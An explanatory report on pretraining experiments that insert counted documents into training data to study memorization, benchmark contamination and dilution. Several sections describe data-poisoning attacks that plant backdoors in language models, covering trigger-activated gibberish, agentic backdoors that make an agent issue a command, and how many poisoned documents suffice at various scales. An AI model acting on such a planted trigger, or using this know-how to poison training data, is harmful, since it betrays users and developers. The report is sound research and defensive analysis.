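# Dose-response experiments that insert controlled numbers of documents into pretraining data

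## What a dose of training documents is and how its effect is measured

In a dose-response experiment, researchers add a known quantity of chosen documents to a language model's pretraining data, train the model, and measure what changed. They then repeat this with more or fewer documents, a larger corpus, or a larger model. The name comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where the same procedure relates the amount of a substance to the size of its effect. The documents can be almost anything, including random strings, pages from old novels, invented biographies, benchmark questions, text meant to plant a hidden behaviour, and stories about AI systems that behave well or badly.

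Much of the disagreement in this literature is about whether an effect depends on the number of inserted documents or on their proportion of the training corpus. If it depends on the number, then a count that is enough to produce the effect in a model with a small corpus is still enough when the corpus is twenty times larger. If it depends on the proportion, the count must also grow twentyfold, because adding other text weakens the effect of a fixed count, which is known as dilution. Published experiments support both answers.

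### How a model takes in a document

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which is split into "high" and "est". A document is one piece of source text, such as a web page, a scientific paper or a forum post. Documents vary greatly in length, so the number of documents is a poor measure of the number of tokens.

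During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and about 3.9 if it was 1 in 50. The forward pass calculates the loss on a batch of text, and the backward pass calculates how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) contributed to that loss. A gradient step, or update, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

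A single document is usually a small part of the batch used for a training update. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with their own documents inserted. Each of the 23,852 updates used 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a page of 1,680 tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text in its batch. The page would usually share a chunk with other text, because developers pack documents end to end and cut the result into fixed lengths. A chunk in the main stage of training is therefore not the same as a document, as *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) points out.

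Averaging the loss over a text of N tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token *i* | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity on a passage may mean that the model has memorized it or that the passage is easy to predict.

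### Training stages and corpus size

Modern language models are trained in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining an open model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining it on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training follows, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. "Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

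The same number of tokens is a different share of the data at each training stage. A million tokens make up 0.001% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix and about 0.000017% of its pretraining mix. Developers also upsample, which means raising the share of one kind of document by repeating it or adding synthetic examples. The count is the number of copies the model trains on, which may therefore differ from the number in the source collection.

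How large should the corpus be? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that, for the best model on a given computing budget, parameters and training tokens should grow in equal measure. Their own model, Chinchilla, gave its name to the rule of thumb that followed: about 20 tokens per parameter. van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted formula behind it:

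L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the corpus grow. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

Under this rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. A fixed number of documents therefore makes up a smaller share of the corpus as the model grows. Larger models also learn more from each token, so comparing models trained this way mixes the effect of the smaller share with the effect of model size. Production models now train on far more tokens than this rule calls for. Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per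 parameter, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the range for recent systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. Developers accept the extra training cost because a small model is cheaper to run. Applying results from 20 tokens per parameter to these systems requires some care.

### One dose, several units

A dose is the quantity of target documents in the training data. Researchers state it as a number of documents, a number of tokens, a number of repeats of one text, or a share of the corpus, and these measures can make the same experiment look very different. For example, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes using 250 poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each.

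| | 12-billion-token corpus | 260-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250 | 250 |
| Tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Share of the corpus | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

The first two rows stay the same across the table and the third falls by a factor of almost 22, so whether the dose changes depends on the unit used to measure it.

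Doses can also differ in how often each text is repeated. A researcher could insert 250 different texts once each, or one text 250 times. If the texts are equally long, the two doses match in number of documents, number of tokens and share of the training data, but their duplication levels are 1 and 250. Repeating one text trains the model far more on that exact wording, while 250 different texts can only teach it what they have in common.

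The total number of inserted tokens can also mislead. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted 79.9 million tokens, in about 818,000 pieces, into the training data for *Hubble*, a suite of models for studying memorization. That is 0.08% of their 100-billion-token corpus, 0.016% of their 500-billion-token one, and 190 times as many tokens as the 250 poisoned documents contain. But the total covers many unrelated texts, and for those inserted only once, the dose that matters is a single short passage.

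The response is whatever the researchers measure in the trained model. For memorization, it may be the loss on the inserted text or how often the model reproduces a passage word for word, and for an invented fact, the rate of correct answers. Poisoning studies often plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the behaviour. Souly and colleagues used perplexity in their main experiments because the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

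### The shapes of a dose-response curve

The simplest curve is a straight line, where every further copy adds the same amount. Banaei and colleagues found one when they inserted scientific papers between 1 and 32 times. Relative to similar held-out papers, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.023 after one copy, 0.080 after four, 0.328 after sixteen and 0.726 after thirty-two, and it showed no sign of leveling off in that range.

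On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the dose adds about the same amount, so going from 64 copies to 128 gains no more than going from one to two. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) reports something close to this for book excerpts repeated up to 128 times in a corpus of about 103 billion tokens. Under ordinary left-to-right training, word-for-word extraction rose with diminishing returns. Changing only the training objective, so that a matched model learned to fill in missing middles of passages, made extraction rise roughly in a straight line over the same range.

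A threshold curve stays flat at low doses and then climbs steeply. A backdoor that followed this curve would be absent at one dose and reliable at a slightly larger one. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the 250-document study with two British institutes, describes this pattern. In that study, 100 documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 did.

An S-shaped curve is the smooth version of a threshold. Pharmacologists commonly write it as

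R(d) = R_max × d^h / (d₅₀^h + d^h)

where d is the dose, R_max the ceiling, d₅₀ the dose that produces half the ceiling, and h the steepness. When h is 1, the dose must grow 81-fold to carry the response from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. When h is 4, a threefold increase does it. An experiment with doses of 100 and 250 and nothing in between cannot tell a steep S from a true threshold.

If a model learned a fact along an S-curve, it would answer incorrectly at low doses, correctly some of the time at middle doses, and reliably at high doses. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) fits such a curve to how accurately a model generates bibliographic records, as a function of each work's citation count. Recall is nearly verbatim at 1,248 citations or more. However, the study did not insert these records, and citation count is only a proxy for how often they appear in the training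 data.

The flat top of the S-shaped curve is saturation, where a model already answers every question correctly and cannot score higher. Two saturated models get the same score even if one needed ten times the dose to get there, so corpora are best compared at doses on the rising part of the curve.

Some of these shapes come from the measure rather than the learning. In the experiment with repeated papers, log-probability rose in a straight line, but the share of inserted papers that Banaei and colleagues could identify individually, with false alarms held to 1%, was 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% at one, two, four and eight copies. Those rates are rough, since there were only about 100 pairs of papers at each level. All-or-nothing measures bend curves further. von Arx and Dieudonné counted a 32-token passage as extractable if the model gave the whole passage a probability of at least 0.1%. That requires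 an average of about 81% per token, so a model that averages 75% fails while one that averages 85% passes comfortably. Steady improvement in the underlying probabilities can therefore show up as a sudden jump. Van Duijn and colleagues report the same objection to claims that abilities emerge abruptly as models grow.

### Why the quantity matters, and why researchers insert it themselves

The last row of the table is the practical issue for poisoning, because growth in training data gives some protection only if an attack's effect depends on the proportion of poisoned documents rather than their number. In that case, an attacker who needs 250 documents against the smaller corpus needs about 5,400 against the larger one.

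For developers, whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters is also a privacy question. Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus reduces memorization of sensitive text, and they recommend dilution as a remedy, which would not help if only the number mattered. The same applies to copyrighted passages. Benchmark questions that leak into a corpus can raise a model's score without improving its skill, so evaluators want to know how many copies it takes to make the score unreliable. Developers may also add documents on purpose, for instance to shape how a model behaves as an AI system. To budget for this, they need to know whether the set of documents has to grow with every new corpus.

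If researchers choose at random which texts to insert and how often, a text's frequency doesn't depend on its simplicity, so a difference in response between doses is evidence of cause. Counting how often texts occur in an existing corpus and checking what a finished model remembers requires no training, but frequent texts differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, a sentence that appears a thousand times may be a stock phrase that any model would predict easily. Wei and colleagues point out that it is hard to separate memorization due to repetition from memorization due to simplicity by observation alone.

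*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) tested how badly observation alone can mislead. The experiments used artificial languages generated by small probabilistic machines, where the researchers could either record how often a feature happened to occur or fix the number exactly. The two methods gave different learning curves, and in one set of experiments the observed trend was the opposite of the causal one. Machines that rarely produced the feature also tended to have structures that distorted the estimate of how hard it was to learn. The size of the error does not carry over from these toy languages to web text, but in web text frequency can be confounded with other properties in many more ways.

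Insertion experiments still need a proper comparison group. Banaei and colleagues paired similar documents and chose one of each pair at random to include in training. Papers from the preprint server arXiv that were left out still became more predictable, by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on many similar ones. Including a paper added only a further 0.023. Comparing the inserted papers before and after training, without a comparison group, would have given nearly three times the real effect of inclusion.

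## How documents are inserted and doses assigned

To measure the effect of a dose, researchers need to know how many copies of each text the model trained on and what the model would have done without them. The *Hubble* suite is a good example because Wei and colleagues trained its core models in pairs. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary web text, and the perturbed model trained on the same text in the same order with the chosen documents inserted. The eight core models cover every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and the two versions of the data.

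### Choosing texts and clearing the corpus

Wei and colleagues inserted texts that represent three risks. For copyright, they used 1,000-character passages from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, along with pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other. For privacy, they used invented biographies, court records and chat logs. For benchmark contamination, they used test questions with the correct answers.

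The researchers inserted one randomly chosen sentence from each paraphrase pair and kept the other out as a control. A model that has not memorized the inserted sentence should assign it a higher probability than the other only about half the time. The Wikipedia passages come from articles written after the web corpus's cutoff date, so the corpus is unlikely to contain earlier copies.

A stray copy is unlikely, but it can spoil a low dose by turning zero copies into one or one into two. It makes almost no difference to a text with 256 copies. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the whole corpus for matches. For texts longer than 40 tokens, they looked for any shared stretch half as long as the text, with a new starting point every quarter of its length. For a 240-token passage, this catches every document that copies at least 180 tokens in a row and none that copies fewer than 120. They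 removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus.

Benchmark questions are often so short that discarding every matching page could have removed too many documents. The researchers instead dropped any question that already appeared word for word in the corpus. Neither search finds paraphrases, so the count is accurate for a particular wording but less accurate for the facts it expresses.

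### Assigning the copies

Wei and colleagues then assigned the texts at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. For the smaller datasets, they used only powers of 16. Early trials with 1-billion-parameter models had shown that this range produced memorization ranging from weak to strong. The groups are very unequal in size. The last column below is calculated from the approximate ratios the researchers give.

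| Copies of each text | Number of texts, relative to the 256-copy group | Share of all insertions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 2% |
| 4 | 10 | 8% |
| 16 | 5 | 16% |
| 64 | 2 | 25% |
| 256 | 1 | 50% |

The smallest group accounts for half of all insertions. If every dose from 1 to 256 had as many texts as the single-copy group, the experiment would have needed six to seven times as many insertions. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep repeated text far below 3% of the corpus, because earlier experiments had found that repetition above that level damaged a model's general performance. A small group was also enough at the highest dose, since a model's predictions vary little once it has strongly memorized a text, and a few texts therefore give a precise average. The differences are much smaller at zero and one copy, so the researchers aimed for more than 1,000 texts at each.

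The zero-copy texts are the comparison group. They come from the same lottery as the others, and the researchers test the same model on them. It might seem that the standard model makes them unnecessary, but a perturbed model finds even the zero-copy biographies more predictable than its standard twin does, much like the left-out papers in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. A direct comparison of the two models would count this familiarity as memory of individual biographies. With both controls, the two effects come apart:

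effect of a text's own copies = perturbed model's score at dose *d* − perturbed model's score at dose 0

effect of the other insertions = perturbed model's score at dose 0 − standard model's score at dose 0

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but chance can still leave one group with easier texts. To reduce this risk in their book-excerpt experiment, von Arx and Dieudonné first scored each excerpt with a model trained only on their web corpus. They discarded excerpts that the model already predicted well, then balanced 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts by perplexity before giving each group its own number of copies, from 1 to 128.

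An imbalance between dose groups can be hard to tell from a real effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted benchmark questions early in training and tested whether any gain remained at the end. They found a statistically significant gain at the lowest and highest doses but not at those in between, and they suspect that the low-dose result came from differences between the groups of questions. An uneven pattern like this is a good reason to check how questions were assigned to doses before looking for other explanations.

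### Splicing the text in and matching the runs

*Hubble*'s packed training sequences are 2,048 tokens long, with a marker between documents. To insert a text, the researchers pick a sequence and splice the text between two of its documents, with a marker on either side. They then cut the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without trimming the inserted text, so the new text replaces old text and the corpus stays the same size.

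The result closely resembles an ordinary document, except that each inserted text stays within a single sequence and no sequence contains more than one inserted text. Packing often splits ordinary documents across sequences, so the inserted copies may be slightly easier to learn than natural ones.

The 79.9 million inserted tokens are split into insertions of roughly 98 tokens each, so they are spread across more sequences than their tiny share of the corpus suggests. They appear in 1.67% of the sequences in the 100-billion-token corpus, with about 17 insertions in each batch, and in 0.34% of the sequences in the 500-billion-token corpus, with an average of 3.4 per batch. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 190 updates in the smaller corpus and once every 930 in the larger.

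Within a pair, the architecture, data order and learning-rate schedule match. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the perturbed models. Comparisons between the two corpora are less controlled, because several things change along with the dilution of the inserted text. Models trained on the larger corpus receive 238,500 updates instead of 48,000, and their learning rate declines more slowly.

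### Ten experiments in one run

Because these insertions are so small, one training run can include several experiments. *Hubble* tests three sets of risks in one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments at once while retraining OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. They made the same changes when training models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

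| Experiment | Tokens changed | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | Added paraphrases of four invented texts at a varying rate |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Added 500,000 synthetic school problems with solutions |
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | Added questions with answers, at 4, 12, 36 or 144 copies |
| Memorization patterns | 246 million | Added conversations, most with a canary at the end, at 1, 4 or 16 copies |
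| Verbatim memorization | 1.1 billion | Removed every occurrence of 1,000 memorized sequences |
| Watermarks | 210 million | Added random noise to the numerical form in which tokens enter the model |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Planted two backdoors with different triggers |
| Forgetting curves | 19 million | Swapped nine entire batches for other text |
| News articles | 152 million | Added articles, whole or in paragraphs, at 1, 10 or 100 copies |
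| Random replacements | 1.5 billion | Swapped ordinary text for more text from the same source |

A canary is a distinctive string that researchers insert to test whether a model memorizes it. Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results for the last two experiments. Another research group designed the last of these without knowing the details of the other experiments.

The knowledge experiment adjusts its dose during training. Every 1,000 updates, an algorithm checks the probability the model assigns to correct answers to questions about the invented texts. If the probability is below a gradually rising target, the algorithm inserts more paraphrases over the next 1,000 updates, and if it is above the target, fewer. Unlike most dose studies, which fix the dose and measure the response, this experiment measures the dose needed to produce a chosen response.

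The control is a version of OLMo-2-1B with the same architecture, random starting values and batches as the model with the experiments, but without the insertions. The two models finished with almost identical losses on unseen text, 2.6088 for the control and 2.6100 for the model with the experiments. On 10,000 benchmark questions that no experiment had inserted, they scored 55.51% and 55.15%. The main run took 15 days on eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs), or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is little compute for this many experiments.

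### Checking for interference

Sharing a run only works if the experiments leave each other alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this precisely. Let Y_i(S) be the outcome of experiment *i* in a run that contains the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Y_i({i}) has the same distribution as Y_i({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment *i* and every set T of the others. In other words, adding any combination of other experiments makes no difference to the result. Ten experiments have 1,024 possible combinations, so nobody is going to test this with full training runs.

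As a shortcut, Bordt and Pawelczyk take a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B saved partway through training and train it for 100 more updates, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text. They measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data they left out. They repeat this for each experiment, and once more with the data from all the experiments together.

They first tried the method on benchmarks, where they expected interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so the method can detect interference of that size. They then applied it to their own experiments and found no significant effect of one on another. Results were similar with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

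This is decent evidence, but a hundred updates may be too few to reveal an interaction that develops slowly over 100,000. Noise can also hide small interactions, since scores on the mathematics test vary by about one point with no intervention. And the method does not work for the verbatim memorization experiment, which requires certain sequences to be absent from all of training, because the checkpoint has already trained on them.

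The shared run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. This is evidence against large distortions but weaker evidence against small ones, because Bordt and Pawelczyk checked whether the same general conclusions held in a newer model, not whether the numbers matched.

Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether the three domains interfere with each other. They trained three extra 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting only the copyright texts in one, only the privacy texts in another and only the benchmark questions in the third. Each model behaved like the combined model on its own kind of text. These were complete runs at the real doses, so slow interactions had time to appear. However, the test covers only interference between domains at one model size, and copies of one benchmark could still affect scores on another.

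### Three ways to run a dose study

Putting many doses in one run is usually the least compute-intensive way to learn how a model's memory of a text grows with the number of copies. A *Hubble* run with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens took 1,130 hours on A100 GPUs, and an 8-billion-parameter run took 7,620. Each run covered all six duplication levels. Separate runs for the five doses above zero would take five times as much compute and teach researchers little more about individual texts.

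Researchers cannot tell from a single run whether the number of copies or their share of the corpus matters, however many doses the run contains, because the corpus size is fixed and the two rise together. They need at least one more run with a corpus of a different size. Even *Hubble* is small when measured by its number of runs. It has thousands of texts but only one core perturbed model for each combination of model size and corpus size. Error bars calculated across texts do not include the variation between training runs.

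This approach can also reach scales few researchers could afford on their own. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes sets of 500 Gutenberg sequences, each set repeated a fixed number of times between 1 and 128. Together, the repeated sets made up 2% of a corpus of about 84 billion tokens. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes adding sequences of this kind to the training data for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The first group of sequences totaled 1.78 billion tokens, or about 0.012% of the training data.

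Experiments that use a production run have weaker control. They have no matching model trained without the insertions, and the developers change the data mix during training for their own reasons. For *Apertus*, the sources for the first training stage held about 8.6 trillion tokens, but the 70-billion-parameter model moved to a second stage after 5 trillion, and that stage included the same Gutenberg sequences again. The smaller model stayed in the first stage for 7 trillion tokens and skipped the second. The planned number of repeats may therefore differ from the number each model trained on, and the two models may not have received the same dose.

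Resuming from a saved checkpoint avoids most of the training compute. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which existing models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters were trained further on three groups of Wikipedia pages, for one, four and six passes respectively. A fourth group was left out of this further training. That group is essential because the models may well have memorized some Wikipedia pages in their original training.

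*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) resumed training from checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and inserted 100 sequences that were published after Pythia's training data ended and checked for overlap with that data. A second set contained the same tokens in shuffled order. Comparing the two sets helps distinguish memorizing a string of tokens from using its structure.

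Checkpoint experiments work well for comparing model sizes, testing a range of doses and studying what a model learns late in training. They cannot show what happens to a dose inserted at the start of training, or how a model would have developed without text it has already trained on. A large dose is also a sudden change in the data. When Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 5% of the text after a checkpoint, the model's loss on ordinary text rose slightly.

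Training a full model for each dose is expensive, but sometimes it is the only option. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied whether documents about AI systems change how often a model chooses a misaligned action, one that conflicts with what its developers intend. It used four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One had the ordinary data, and one had most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had about 1% extra synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

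These conditions needed separate training runs. Within one run, a model can memorize one biography and not another, so the second can serve as a control for the first. But the model has a single overall tendency to choose misaligned actions, and every document about AI may shift it, so no part of the model is left untreated for comparison. Two doses of such documents in one run would add up to a larger dose, and if a run mixed good and bad examples, nobody could separate their effects.

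A training run can include several backdoors if they have different triggers, as Bordt and Pawelczyk's did. Comparing doses across backdoors in the same run would be riskier, because they would all have to produce the same behaviour, and learning one might make the next easier to learn.

Each of the four models took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train, so a curve with six doses would take about 120,000. To save money, Tice and colleagues started some further variants from the ordinary model's checkpoint and added the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or in a final 1 billion tokens after it. Documents added late affected the base models more than the same kind of documents spread through training, so these shorter runs cannot simply replace full ones. The budget also did not allow repeating a run with different random starting values. The reported error bars come from asking each question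 in eight formats, so they do not measure how much the answers would change if a second model were trained with the same dose.

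## How to tell whether count or proportion governs an effect

Suppose a model recites a passage half the time after training on 16 copies of it. In a corpus five times larger, the same model would need 16 copies to do this if count governs the effect, and 80 if proportion does. The true number may lie in between, so it helps to quantify how strongly the larger corpus dilutes the copies.

### The dilution exponent

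Let N be the count, D the number of tokens in the corpus and P the number of parameters. (In the usual formula for compute-optimal training, N stands for parameters instead.) For a model of fixed size, assume that the count needed for a given response follows a power law:

N = c × D^g

The constant c depends on the text, the model and the chosen response. "Dilution exponent" is this report's shorthand for the exponent g, not an established term. When g is 0, the needed count stays the same however large the corpus gets. When g is 1, the count must grow in proportion to the corpus. When g is 0.5, a corpus 100 times larger requires 10 times as many documents.

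Two corpora are enough for an estimate if researchers know which counts produce the same response in each. Dividing N₂ = c × D₂^g by N₁ = c × D₁^g removes the constant, and taking logarithms gives

g = log(N₂/N₁) / log(D₂/D₁)

In an invented example, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens produce the same recall as 64 copies in 500 billion. Then g = log 4 / log 5, or about 0.86, which is strong but incomplete dilution. If the same exponent held at Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the passage would need about 1,200 copies to produce the same recall, compared with 16 if g were 0 and 2,400 if g were 1.

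The formula needs different counts that give the same response, but papers often report different responses to the same count. A weaker response in the larger corpus shows that g is above 0 but gives little indication of its size. Suppose recall after 16 copies falls from 50% to 20% when the corpus grows fivefold. On an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 1, returning to 50% would take 64 copies, so g is 0.86. With a steepness of 4, it would take only 23 copies, and g is about 0.22. Researchers therefore need enough doses in each corpus to trace the rising part of both curves.

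Souly and colleagues collected this kind of data in fine-tuning by adding poisoned examples to datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. They fitted a formula to the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B. By that formula, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest, so g is about 0.02. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same results. Also, a short fine-tuning run gives a model much less time to forget than pretraining does.

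### Varying the model, the corpus or both

Larger models usually learn from fewer examples, so a fuller version of the power law also includes model size:

N = c × D^g × P^(−s)

Here s describes how quickly the needed count falls as models grow. Researchers can hold the corpus fixed and vary the model, hold the model fixed and vary the corpus, or grow both together under compute-optimal training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues did all three in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025). They inserted benchmark questions into web text and measured how much better models scored on those questions than on held-out ones.

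| What stays fixed | What varies | What the comparison measures | Gain in score from the inserted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus of 7 billion tokens | Model size, 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters | s | 4 copies: rises from 5 to 20 percentage points |
| Model with 124 million parameters | Corpus, about 5 to 37 billion tokens | g | 12 copies: falls from 18 points to no detectable gain |
| About 20 tokens per parameter | Model and corpus together | g − s | No consistent trend |

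If the corpus is fixed, a given count is also a fixed proportion, so varying the model cannot show which of them matters. Varying the corpus while the model stays the same does separate them. When both grow together, D is proportional to P, and the equation becomes

N ∝ P^(g − s)

A flat result means that g and s are about equal. Both could be 0, or both could be 1, in which case dilution is complete but the greater efficiency of larger models offsets it.

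With four copies inserted, moving from the smallest model to the largest on 7 billion tokens raised the gain by 15 points. Training the largest model on its compute-optimal corpus of about 32 billion tokens reduced its gain from 20 points to 16. The dilution is visible here because the model stayed the same. But the compute-optimal models with 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters both gained about 16 points, and someone who saw only those two results might conclude that a larger corpus makes no difference.

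Forgetting may partly explain why the two effects cancel. Bordt and colleagues also took two partly trained OLMo models, inserted four copies of benchmark questions, and continued training with ordinary data. The larger model had 5.9 times as many parameters, and its forgetting curve matched the smaller one's when it received 5.9 times as many tokens. Compute-optimal training increases the corpus in proportion to parameters, so models of different sizes could forget similar amounts.

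Experiments on invented biographies suggest that the cancellation can be almost exact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact from its training data falls roughly as P^(−1.15). If frequency is all that matters for a model of a given size, then g is 1 and s is 1.15. With compute-optimal training, where the corpus grows in proportion to P, the needed count would fall only as P^(−0.15). Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would lower it by about 37%, for instance from 250 documents to 157, while the corpus grew almost 22-fold. A nearly constant count is therefore compatible with complete dilution, although these measurements are for facts rather than backdoors and do not show that dilution is complete for poisoning.

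Souly and colleagues recognize that larger models' efficiency could offset dilution in their poisoning experiments. To check this, they also trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the compute-optimal number of tokens, so corpus size varied fourfold at each model size.

The difference between g and g − s matters most for models trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Suppose 250 documents suffice for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a compute-optimal corpus of 160 billion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Llama 3, the same model would still need only 250 documents if g is 0, but about 23,000 if g is 1. Both values are consistent with a required count that stays constant across compute-optimal models.

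Theory gives another reason to keep the designs apart. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple regression model whose behaviour can be calculated exactly, with loss of accuracy on clean data as the response. This loss grows as a power of the poisoned share, and the exponent depends on whether the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed or data is plentiful relative to parameters. An exponent measured under one way of scaling parameters and data may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same poison.

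### How the choice of doses limits the conclusion

In the main poisoning experiments, 100 documents failed and 250 worked at every model size. Each model's threshold could be anywhere between those two numbers, so the results don't establish that the threshold is constant. One model might need 101 documents and another 250, which differ by a factor of about 2.5.

This uncertainty is tolerable when corpus sizes span a wide range. The compute-optimal corpora differ in size by a factor of almost 22, so a 2.5-fold difference in either direction puts g − s between about −0.3 and 0.3. That rules out the needed count growing in proportion to the corpus when model and corpus size increase together. For a model of fixed size, the corpora differ only fourfold, and the same 2.5-fold difference would allow g to be as high as 0.66. Success and failure alone therefore cannot rule out considerable dilution,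 although the underlying perplexity measurements are more detailed.

In general, if neighbouring doses differ by a factor of q and the corpora by a factor of k, a comparison of thresholds leaves g uncertain by

± log q / log k

Determining g to within 0.1 requires doses no more than 17% apart if the corpora differ fivefold in size, or 58% apart if they differ a hundredfold. *Hubble* uses fourfold dose steps and corpora that differ fivefold, so thresholds alone would leave an uncertainty of 0.86 in either direction, which is almost the full range between count and proportion. Smooth measures such as loss are more useful there because researchers can interpolate between doses.

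Spacing doses more closely does not help if training runs vary too much. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put 50,000 poisoned documents in the pretraining data of each of three models, which had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. After post-training, the backdoor worked on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, respectively. These three figures cannot give a reliable exponent, because each comes from a single run and runs can differ widely. In the same study, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three 4-billion-parameter models trained with the same, higher dose.

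### What to count and which response to compare

Hu and colleagues also found that 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any model size they tested. This seems to contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, but the two studies used different doses and measured different responses. The poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues report imply an average of about 200 tokens per document, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study, so their 250 documents contain about 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. The responses differ even more. Souly and colleagues tested whether a model produced gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested whether an agent issued a particular command after several further stages of training. Within a single study, measuring the dose in documents or in tokens gives the same g as long as the average document length stays the same.

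It also matters whether the count refers to copies of a text or to different texts with the same content. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the invented biographies instead of exact copies. At high doses, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at supplying personal details when given only a name. Counting copies and counting paraphrases can therefore give different thresholds for the same fact, and an exponent measured for word-for-word recall may not apply to knowledge of the fact.

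Some researchers plot the response against the final count of target documents, and others against the number the model has seen so far. The second method yields many data points from a few runs. If two runs have different poisoning rates, the one with the lower rate will have processed more clean data by the time it reaches the same count. Souly and colleagues used this comparison when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with several poisoning rates, and found similar attack success at equal counts. However, those runs lasted only 300 updates, or about 0.6 billion tokens. They show that clean data mixed in over a short period makes little difference. Over a full training run, the effect of dilution also depends on how much the model forgets across hundreds of billions of tokens, and plotting the response at the end of training against the final count takes that forgetting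 into account.

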